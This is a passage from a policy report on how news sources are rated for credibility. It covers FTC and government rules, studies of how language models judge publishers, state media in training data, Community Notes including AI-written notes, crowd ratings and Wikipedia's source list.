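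Free Press (2026), a progressive media group, objected that the FTC must still prove that a company made a material misrepresentation likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the agency's earlier AI cases concerned false claims about products. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, called the policy an "unconstitutional sham" and reported that a former FTC lawyer had sarcastically asked for a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which ideologies to support. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already described letters warning companies to change their editorial practices as a tool of informal censorship. It was writing about NewsGuard, but a policy that threatens legal action over a chatbot's answers raises the same worry.

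The proposal isn't final. Public comments closed on July 31, and the next stage is processing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Even a final version would have limited legal force. A policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue, and all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, as BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes. A developer may still change its product to avoid FTC action.

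### Buying "unbiased" AI

The federal government also sets conditions for the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and get documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy.

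A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It has to choose some product, and it can reasonably want accurate answers for its own staff. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing instructions and test results, so officials needn't always judge the answers themselves. A vendor that uses source ratings could therefore presumably satisfy the neutrality rule by showing users which ratings it applies.

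Developers usually sell versions of the same model to everyone, so if changing that model to win a federal contract costs less than maintaining a separate version, private users will also get a model that follows the government's idea of neutrality. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what American recipients say outside the funded programme. A vendor could rely on that principle if an agency objected to its public chatbot, but would have a weaker case if it had changed the public version only to save money.

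### Europe, India and Russia

The European Media Freedom Act gives news outlets a privilege on the largest online platforms without requiring a rating of their accuracy. Under Article 18, an outlet declares that it discloses its ownership, is editorially independent of governments and parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must normally give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing or restricting a story for breaking the platform's rules.

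The privilege is a right to a hearing, so a bad outlet that obtains it gains a day's delay rather than a recommendation. Platforms first decide which outlets are independent, and where they doubt that an outlet is properly supervised, they ask the national regulator or self-regulatory body. In a country whose ruling party controls the regulator, that check could favour outlets friendly to the party. The article doesn't cover search engines, and it wouldn't help a newspaper that a chatbot never retrieves.

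The EU's Digital Services Act creates another kind of certified body, the trusted flagger. A national authority grants this status to organisations with expertise in finding illegal content, and platforms must give their reports priority. The platform still decides whether to remove anything, and the authority can revoke the status of a flagger that sends too many inaccurate reports. The state accredits these organisations to spot what the law already forbids, such as counterfeit goods or images of child abuse. A false story is usually legal, so a trusted flagger has no special power over it. Illegal hate speech is a harder category because deciding whether a post qualifies often involves a political judgement.

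India's government went much further in April 2023, when it changed the rules for online platforms so that a state fact-checking unit could label information about the central government's own business "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up risked losing its legal protection against lawsuits over what users write. Because a lawsuit could cost far more than deleting a post, platforms would tend to delete anything the unit had marked.

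The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges split in January 2024, with Gautam Patel objecting that the government would be judging its own cause. A third judge broke the tie against the government that September, and the court struck the rule down as a violation of free speech and equality, among other rights. The government's press office still publishes fact-checks, but platforms don't face that penalty for ignoring them. A government that disputes a story has the same right as any other subject of a news report to say so and publish its evidence.

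Russia's approach depends on imitation. The Global Fact-Checking Network launched in 2025 with its own code and a name much like that of the International Fact-Checking Network. Its founders include TASS, the state news agency, and an organisation from the Dialog group, which has close ties to the Kremlin. The US Treasury sanctioned Dialog in 2024 over Russian efforts to influence the American election. An AI system that trusted any site calling itself an accredited fact-checker could easily accept the network's members. Its developer has to check who accredited each site, and this network's accreditation leads back to a government with a strong interest in the verdicts.

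### Rules that leave the verdict alone

American law has a model for regulating raters without taking over their judgements. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 allows regulators to require disclosures and police conflicts of interest, but forbids them to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. A similar law for news ratings could require rating firms to publish their criteria, name their large customers, keep sales staff away from analysts, and answer publishers' complaints by a deadline. It could also require AI developers to tell users when a filter has removed sources. Officials could check compliance with these rules without judging the accuracy of news stories.

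Some procedural rules still require someone to judge what is true. If a law requires a rater to correct errors, someone must decide what counts as an error. If it requires only that the rater reply to a complaint with reasons and publish the complaint beside the score, officials can check that the rater replied and leave readers to judge the reply. The weaker rule is safer for a government to enforce, even though it lets a rater refuse to fix a bad score.

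Disclosure rules can also be more political than they look. California once required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take public positions on disputed categories. A duty to explain what a chatbot's developer considers misinformation might fail for the same reason. A duty to state that the chatbot excludes sites scoring below 60 on a named rating would have a better chance of surviving because it is more factual.

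Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest to keep neutral, but even they can be enforced selectively. Antitrust law doesn't mention journalism, yet the FTC used it to demand eight years of records from a rating firm that the FTC's chairman had publicly accused of censorship. A new disclosure law could be used the same way if officials could choose which raters to investigate and how much to ask for. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring every certifier above a certain size to file the same short form on the same date, and by requiring the agency to get a judge's approval before asking for more.

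## AI developers and their models as judges of sources

An AI system whose developer uses no rating firm still has to choose between sources, and a law that regulates rating firms does not cover those choices. Engineers make some of them when they write ranking rules and instructions, and the rest depend on what the model learned about publishers during training. Most chatbots probably pick most of their sources this way, since Microsoft is the only AI company that has confirmed using outside source ratings.

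### What developers disclose

Developers disclose little about how they choose sources. In its European filings, Microsoft mentions authority scores and filters for "low authority" pages, but not the weights behind them. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, point to leaked system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. If the prompts are genuine, which the developers haven't confirmed, they instruct popular chatbots to consider a source's credibility, relevance and freshness when searching the web. Under such an instruction, the model still has to judge which sources are credible.

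AI models don't always identify unreliable sources. In 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended eating rocks. Google attributed such answers to low-quality sources, which its model had apparently failed to identify as such.

### Asking models to rate publishers

Researchers can learn more by asking the models directly. Yang and Menczer posted their study in 2023 and later extended it to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, most of them released in 2024. They gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, without any content, and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it didn't know the site. They then compared the answers with Lin and colleagues' merged quality score.

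The models agreed with each other much more than with the human experts behind that score. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two raters put the sites in the same order.) Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones guessed. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. The invented Millbrook Courier could be confused with another paper in the same way, since many towns have a newspaper called the Courier.

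In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models read the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and label each outlet reliable or unreliable, with no definition of either word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), found the same range with three models and 2,302 outlets. The models disagreed with NewsGuard more often about the outlets it considers reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 32 and 35 percent of these unreliable, respectively.

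Those errors would matter more in a real search than in the study, where nearly half the outlets were unreliable. Suppose 10 of 100 sites in a set of search results are unreliable. A model that catches 95 percent of them but rejects 32 percent of the reliable sites would remove 9 or 10 unreliable sites and about 29 reliable ones.

All six models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues doubt that the models have partisan preferences. They suggest that respectable conservative outlets share vocabulary with conspiracy sites, and that the models learned to associate that vocabulary with misinformation. The models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" among the words that had led them to call a homepage unreliable.

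NewsGuard's cut-off could also explain some of the difference. The comparison treats every outlet scoring 60 or more as equally reliable. If the conservative outlets in that group tend to score closer to 60, even an impartial model would reject more of them.

Yang and Menczer's data avoid this problem because they allow a site-by-site comparison. For 2,683 sites whose audiences have a known political leaning, the researchers subtracted the experts' rating from each model's. In seven of the nine models, the difference was significantly more favourable to left-leaning sites. Models that simply rated everything near the middle would have produced the opposite pattern, since right-leaning sites have lower expert ratings and would have gained the most. The lean is therefore probably real, but it is measured relative to the experts' ratings. If human raters already mark conservative outlets too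 low, as NewsGuard's critics believe, most of these models add to that bias.

Adding one sentence to the instructions could change the models' judgements. When told to identify as Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites, and when told to identify as Democrats, eight favoured left-leaning ones. Models told to identify as Independents came closest to the experts' judgements, closer even than models with no assigned politics. A developer could use such an instruction to reduce bias, but a chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might rate the user's favourite outlets as more reliable.

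The models in both studies date from spring 2025 or earlier. Today's models know more and can look up a site they don't recognise, so they probably make fewer mistakes like the one about aldf.com. It is less clear that they judge familiar outlets better. GPT-3.5, which Yang and Menczer tested for comparison, matched the experts exactly as well as the newer models did on average, and o1-mini, which OpenAI built for complex reasoning, made more errors than the other OpenAI models tested.

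### The pull of a familiar name

A model can reproduce a publisher's reputation without assessing its journalism. When Loru and colleagues replaced the homepage text with just the web address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, while Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed sites and false alarms.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) turned six articles on mundane subjects into screenshots and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, whether each screenshot came from a credible, trustworthy news source, and measured the odds it gave to "Yes" over "No". The odds were about 550 to 1 under the New York Times's name and about 1 to 100 under the National Enquirer's. The model's ranking of the eight newspapers tested largely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's, with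 a rank correlation of 0.88, though with so few outlets the true figure could be far lower.

Those odds are less alarming than they look, because the question was about the source and the name was the best evidence about it on the page. In a more worrying second test, Liao and Cao wrote a well-sourced and a suspicious version of the same facts and put each under different names. The name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article did, and a suspicious article under a respected name still got a "Yes". A logo with no readable name also had a strong effect, so a forger could presumably gain a newspaper's credibility by copying its logo.

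A publisher's record is a good reason to believe its reports more readily, but warning signs in a story should count against that story whoever published it. Larger models may be more likely to let a publisher's name override those signs, since the name's effect grew with size across the seven models Liao and Cao tested. They also describe a study by Khan and colleagues, who found that twelve text models' preferences for certain sources could outweigh the content and persisted despite instructions to ignore them. Developers can reduce the effect of the name. Liao and Cao cut the override by 41 percent by adjusting the part of the model's internal activity that carried the newspaper's credibility.

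New sites have no reputation for a model to rely on. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, 30 of which appeared after the release of the model they used, Llama 3.3. They first tried an existing method that relies heavily on information from a model's training. It rated the factuality of 85 percent of the sites correctly, and most of its errors were on the 30 new sites.

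Their own system rates a site without being given its name. It checks each article against evidence from a Google search and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. Recent articles count for more, and one published three years before the site's newest gets a quarter of the newest one's weight. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, then converts the weighted totals into a rating for the site. The system got 95 percent of the ratings right.

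The AI system had an advantage over human raters in how much it read: an average of 84 articles per site, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check requires its reviewers to read at least five full stories. But the system's ratings were checked against Media Bias/Fact Check's own, and a Google search for evidence can turn up the same fact-checks that Media Bias/Fact Check uses.

### What AI search systems cite

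A model's rating of a publisher is only one influence on what it cites. Yang's citation study covers 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, in which people compared answers from 12 AI search models. Only 9 percent of the citations were to news outlets, and another 10 percent were to social media, where rating a whole website would be of little use.

| Among news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
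|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Yang classified an outlet as left-leaning if Democrats shared it on Twitter much more than Republicans did. By this measure, the New York Times and CNN both count as centre. The imbalance is still striking because outlets with mostly Republican audiences hardly appear. Like the gap in NewsGuard's averages, this imbalance doesn't by itself show unfair treatment. DeVerna and colleagues also found that models with web search mostly cited liberal sources when checking political claims.

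Business arrangements may also affect which outlets OpenAI's system cites. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35 percent of its news citations. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, all near the top of OpenAI's list, had signed content deals with the company. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, isn't in the top 20. OpenAI's partners are mostly good sources, and their articles may be easier for its system to reach. But if a rating firm had similar ties to the outlets it rated, people would question its independence.

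AI search is not necessarily more selective than older tools. Yang describes a test in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool returned more low-quality material than Google News, especially for queries about right-wing parties, although its results leaned slightly less to the left.

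Users didn't seem to prefer answers with better sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the sources made a significant difference to the choice. Users did prefer longer answers. Most questions weren't political, though, and someone trying out chatbots on a comparison site may care less about sources than someone with a medical question.

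### State media

If a developer gives all text equal weight, the publishers that produce the most have the most influence, and governments can afford to produce a lot. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traces Chinese state material from the training text to the models' answers.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, contained such passages. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older open model, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 extra documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government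 than the original model's.

Commercial models behave as if they had learned from the same material. Nine annotators compared answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions without knowing each answer's original language, and rated the one first written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more models favoured the government when answering in the local language instead of English. This last finding is only a correlation, but the training experiment provides a plausible cause. When the team later reran its main tests on newer models, all of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

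Source ratings would solve only part of this problem, because ordinary commercial sites can republish state material. A developer would have to search for the text itself to find those copies. If matching documents made up 24 percent of a collection, giving them a tenth of the normal weight would reduce their share to about 3 percent.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, has raised a similar concern about American models. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD's comment on the FTC's AI proposal, reports that state-aligned media are overrepresented in the models' answers about international conflicts. FDD attributes this to state outlets publishing a great deal, not needing paywalls and sharing their stories widely.

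This is consistent with Yang's finding that low-quality sources are rare, because a state-funded outlet can have a good quality score. Qatar-funded Al Jazeera was among the three news outlets Google's models cited most, and it is classed as high-quality in Yang's data. FDD names Qatar as one of the governments trying to influence AI answers.

FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial state. Someone would have to decide which states are adversaries, though not whether a story is true. FDD's examples of governments that try to shape AI answers include Turkey, a NATO ally. A label naming the state that controls each outlet would avoid that decision and tell users more.

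Developers aren't always independent of the state. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. Letting developers in China choose sources therefore leaves much of the choice to the government.

### Grading models with ratings they may have learned

The studies of models' credibility ratings used NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check or a score built partly from them as the standard. The models' training data probably included information about those ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its verdicts on the open web, and newspapers report some of NewsGuard's scores. NewsGuard also says on its website that its data help "fine-tune" generative AI models, although Skibinski has said AI companies bought only its exclusion of state media.

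If a test compares models' reliability scores with a rater's, a model that copies the rater can do better than a model with better judgement. Suppose the rater's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with publishers' true reliability. One model copies the rater imperfectly, so its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the rater's. Another model ignores the rater and reads the articles, and its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true reliability. If all the errors are independent, the second model's scores have a correlation of only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 with the rater's, so it does worse on the test, even though the first model's scores have a correlation of only 0.63 with true reliability.

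| | Correlation with the rater | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the rater | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Model that reads the articles | 0.63 | 0.90 |

A researcher who can see only the first column would choose the wrong model. Citation audits have the same weakness if the developer has already filtered its search results with the ratings the researcher uses.

Some evidence suggests that models do repeat what they have read. They can rate a site from its address alone. Models from rival companies also agree closely in their ratings, which Yang and Menczer attribute to shared training text. Loru and colleagues asked 50 Italian volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose and rank criteria for judging news sites. The Gemini system consistently put disclosure of ownership in its top three, as a professional rater might, while the volunteers rarely chose it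 and often ranked it last.

Still, the models seem to have absorbed publishers' general reputations, which formal ratings only partly shape. If they had merely copied the raters, they would have matched them better than 0.50 and wouldn't have widened the political gap. Someone could manipulate those reputations. Yang and Menczer warn that bad actors could set up fake review sites for news sources and models might then learn from the reviews.

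Models could also influence raters. NewsGuard says its analysts use several AI tools. If those tools already tend to treat an outlet as unreliable, they could affect its next rating, and later models could learn from that rating.

Better tests would use sites too new to have a reputation, hide their names, and have people verify the stories independently. Eldifrawi and colleagues did the first two. It also helps to compare models' ratings with more than one standard. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert ratings and with surveys of people from different political camps.

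### Should developers judge alone?

Developers can assess sources faster than rating firms can, because a model can read dozens of articles on a new site the day it appears, while an analyst may not review the site for months. A model can also judge individual claims, and could in principle rate a local newspaper as reliable on the town budget but not on vaccines.

Models' ability to judge claims is less certain. DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on claims that PolitiFact had rated. Reasoning models did hardly better than standard ones, and web search helped only moderately, even though the verdicts were online. PolitiFact's six-step scale made the task harder, because a model that answered "False" instead of "Pants on Fire" was marked wrong. Current models would presumably do better.

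A developer could let its sources get worse without losing many customers, because users who would notice absurd advice, such as to eat rocks, usually don't notice when a plausible answer comes from a poor source. Yang's comparisons suggest that many users miss bad sources, and FDD cites a Pew study in which people clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries only 1 percent of the time. This weakens the usual argument for trusting a company to judge sources, which is that dissatisfied customers will leave.

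Competition between developers gives publishers somewhat better protection. Yang measured how similar AI systems' citations are, on a scale where 1 means that two systems cite the same outlets in the same proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored only 0.11 to 0.58. A newspaper missing from OpenAI's search results may therefore appear in Perplexity's. This protection is weaker for an outlet with an undeserved bad reputation, because models from different companies give outlets largely similar credibility ratings.

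The strongest objection to relying on developers alone is that outsiders can't see how sources are judged. The Courier's editor can look up its NewsGuard score of 55, see which criteria it failed, and dispute the findings. No document records what a chatbot's model has learned about the paper. The editor could ask the chatbot for a rating, but the answer might change with the instructions or the next version, and it might have little to do with whether the system retrieves the Courier's stories. Even the developer would have to run tests to find out, but these needn't be expensive. Liao and Cao's main experiment used eight newspaper names and six articles, and a developer could run something similar on every new model before release.

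## Crowds and competing raters

Anyone can rerun the decisions of Community Notes, the system in which volunteers attach corrections to posts on the social network X, because X publishes both the code and the ratings. Nobody outside a developer can see why its chatbot trusts one publisher over another. Community Notes volunteers judge posts, but the system's method of combining their votes could work for publishers too. It was designed to address a complaint that critics make about rating firms, that one political side gets to judge the other.

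### How a note gets published

X users with an established account, a verified phone number and a clean record can apply to become contributors. New contributors must rate other people's notes before they can write their own. A note is a short explanation of what is wrong or missing in a post, usually with a link to a source. Only contributors see it at first, and they rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

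When the program began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note passed if 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", so a big enough group could push through whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating by adding up four terms:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" one as 0. The general mean, *μ*, reflects how generously people rate notes overall, *i*ᵤ how lenient the rater is, and *i*ₙ how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint. Each viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle, so if both are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

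Nobody tells the program who is on the left or the right. It looks for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, but penalizes large values five times more heavily for the first three terms than for the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes support for a note to shared politics where it can, and *i*ₙ reflects only the support that politics and leniency can't explain. The note's score is *i*ₙ alone. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), which lists some further checks, the score must be at least 0.40 and the note's viewpoint must be within 0.5 of the middle.

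Take two invented notes with 100 ratings each. Left-leaning raters sit at +1 on the line and right-leaning ones at −1, everyone is equally lenient, and the general mean is 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, the left's average rating of a note is 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ and the right's is 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. The viewpoint cancels out when we average the two:

*i*ₙ = (left's average + right's average) / 2 − 0.2

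| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 88 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 1 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| "Helpful" overall | 89% | 75% |
| Passes the old 84% rule? | Yes | No |
| Note term *i*ₙ | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

Note A is more popular, but nearly all of its support comes from one side. Laprevotte estimates that the penalties work like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness, which would lower the scores to about 0.29 for Note A and 0.50 for the other note. Another thousand "helpful" ratings from the left would raise Note A only to about 0.30. Laprevotte shows that support from like-minded raters can also lower a note's score.

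The line represents whatever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters. An expert told the Oversight Board that the model could sort a country's contributors by their opinion of a soccer star. X uses only one line to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). In a country divided by religion and language as well as party, two large groups that usually disagree could approve a note that is unfair to a small third group.

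The original version also ignored raters whose judgements matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. The filter is a sensible way to remove vandals, but it also removes some honest dissenters.

### Good notes, mostly late or missing

In a survey by Twitter's own researchers, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22 percent. Republicans in particular found the new selection more helpful. An outside study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found 97 percent of them entirely accurate.

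*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reposts fall by 62 percent on average once a community note appears. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found a larger effect on right-leaning posts (55 percent) than on left-leaning ones (42 percent), which suggests that notes also work on people who don't already trust fact-checks.

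According to Laprevotte, though, X publishes only 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. A misleading post gets half of its reposts within 5.75 hours, and Chuai and colleagues found that only 13.5 percent of published notes had appeared by then. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 53 percent if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

The rule blocks some good notes, although many unpublished notes simply get too few ratings and some deserve to be rejected. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied misleading election posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and found that users never saw the note on 74 percent of them. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that the system gives partisans a veto over corrections they dislike. He coordinates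 the European fact-checkers' network, whose members compete with notes for Meta's support, but the veto follows directly from the formula. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they target. Published notes can also disappear as polarised ratings come in, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

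The crowd also relies on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that notes on misleading narratives that others had already documented were especially likely to cite fact-checkers. If fact-checkers close for lack of money, contributors will have fewer fact-checks to link to. Community Notes changes who decides whether readers see a correction, but it still depends on other people's reporting.

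### When AI writes the notes

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. A program must first pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit on submissions depends on how contributors rate its notes. People still do all the rating. By September 2026, the number of notes X published each day had risen by 86 percent.

Most of the AI notes come from one AI writer that X's parent company, SpaceXAI, built on its Grok models. In June 2026, this writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones. On 42 percent of the posts with a published note, no human had proposed a note.

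Studies differ on whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X published 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes over seven months. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a single AI writer and found that X published 13 percent of its notes, compared with 18 percent of human notes. But raters judged fewer of the AI writer's notes unhelpful (1.1 percent, compared with 4.1 percent). The AI writer submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which probably explains part of the difference.

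SpaceXAI's note writer is designed to avoid wasting volunteers' time. One model picks the posts most likely to end up with a published note, others reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like, and another deletes notes that get poor early ratings. The first model passes only 17 percent of posts in the largest stream of candidates. Volunteers still have the final say on each note, but a program that predicts their approval now determines much of what they vote on. It will tend to skip a false claim that one side will defend, even if the evidence against it is excellent. Anyone can check this, because SpaceXAI has published the program's code.

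### Meta's version

Meta built its own Community Notes from X's code after deciding that professional fact-checkers were too biased. It publishes much less about the results than X does. In September 2025, Meta reported that 70,000 contributors had proposed 15,000 notes and that it had published 6 percent of them, according to Dataconomy's *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (2025). A year later, it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026.

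Mündges compares those 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels on Meta's platforms in the European Union in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the first figure is for notes and the second is for posts, including copies that software labelled automatically. Meta can also attach a note to near-identical posts, but only within the same app and if enough contributors agree. The company says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the fact-checking program.

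They are different posts, however. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of the debunked posts on X. He also collected 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 midterms for *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers hadn't been allowed to check. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context.

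Mantzarlis had to collect the notes himself because Meta shows only those from the previous 24 hours. Meta doesn't release the ratings or the rejected notes, although it told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's. In September the Oversight Board (2026) asked Meta to release that information before any expansion. Without the ratings, outsiders can't check Meta's claim that people who usually disagree approved each note.

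### Asking ordinary people about outlets

In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a crowd could rate publishers. In two surveys, they asked roughly 2,000 Americans how familiar they were with 60 mainstream, highly partisan and fake news sites and how much they trusted each one.

Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than Republicans did. Pennycook and Rand averaged each party's ratings separately and weighted the two averages equally, so that the larger group would not decide the result. If 700 Democrats give a site 4 out of 5 on average and 300 Republicans give it 2, the plain average is 3.4 and the balanced one is 3.0. With balancing, every mainstream outlet except one scored higher than every partisan or fake site. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. Rand's later work on Twitter suspensions also used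 a politically balanced panel.

People mostly distrusted sites they had never heard of, which helped the crowd identify the fake sites in the study because those sites were obscure. When Pennycook and Rand dropped ratings from people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad, presumably because the people who know a fake site are often its fans.

Averaging crowd ratings hurts little-known papers like the Millbrook Courier. Suppose 1,000 people across the country rate it. Three live nearby and give it 4 out of 5, and the other 997 have never heard of it and give it 1.5. Its average is 1.51. Counting only the people who know the paper would raise its score to 4, but that score would depend on three people, one of whom could be related to the owner. A crowd can easily rate CNN or Infowars, but somebody has to read the stories to rate a local paper or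 a new site in a small language.

Balancing is also a weaker test than the one Community Notes uses. A site that one party rates 5 and the other rates 1 gets a balanced score of 3, the same as a site both parties rate 3. A developer who wants agreement across the parties should look at the lower of the two parties' average ratings.

A crowd whose ratings affect what people read is also worth manipulating. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers on both sides still agreed about source quality after learning that their ratings might influence a social media feed. That is encouraging, but those workers had no stake in the sites they rated. A publisher that could lose traffic would have good reason to ask its readers to vote.

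### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's editors argue about sources in public, and anyone may take part. When the same outlet keeps coming up on a noticeboard, or a formal discussion settles its status, editors add it to a list of frequently discussed sources, with a short summary and links to the arguments. After a formal discussion, an editor who wasn't involved writes up the consensus and is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. Editors can rate an outlet generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. They can also "deprecate" it, which means that editors should normally avoid citing it and the software can warn anyone who tries.

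The entries can be more specific than a score. Fox News has had one rating for politics and science and another for its other news. Editors deprecated Newsmax in 2020. In 2021 they narrowly decided against deprecating China Daily, partly because China has few other usable sources, but advised using it cautiously, for example to cite the Chinese government's official position. NewsGuard also rates China Daily above Newsmax, but its score of 44.5 for China Daily doesn't show editors what the paper is good for.

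The best-known disputes concern who takes part. When Wikipedia editors decided in 2017 that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable, the newspaper called the decision a politically motivated attack on the free press and pointed out how few people had voted. In 2024, editors judged the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Dozens of Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to intervene, but the foundation replied that it doesn't make such decisions. In 2025, Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder and now one of its harshest critics, proposed that the site abolish its source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

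Unlike Community Notes, Wikipedia doesn't require a result to have support from people who usually disagree. If the editors who take part share an outlook, their consensus will probably reflect it. But they have to give reasons, which stay online, and anyone can reopen the question with new evidence. Language models train on Wikipedia, so they already absorb some of these decisions through the sources its articles cite or omit.

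### Choosing your own rater

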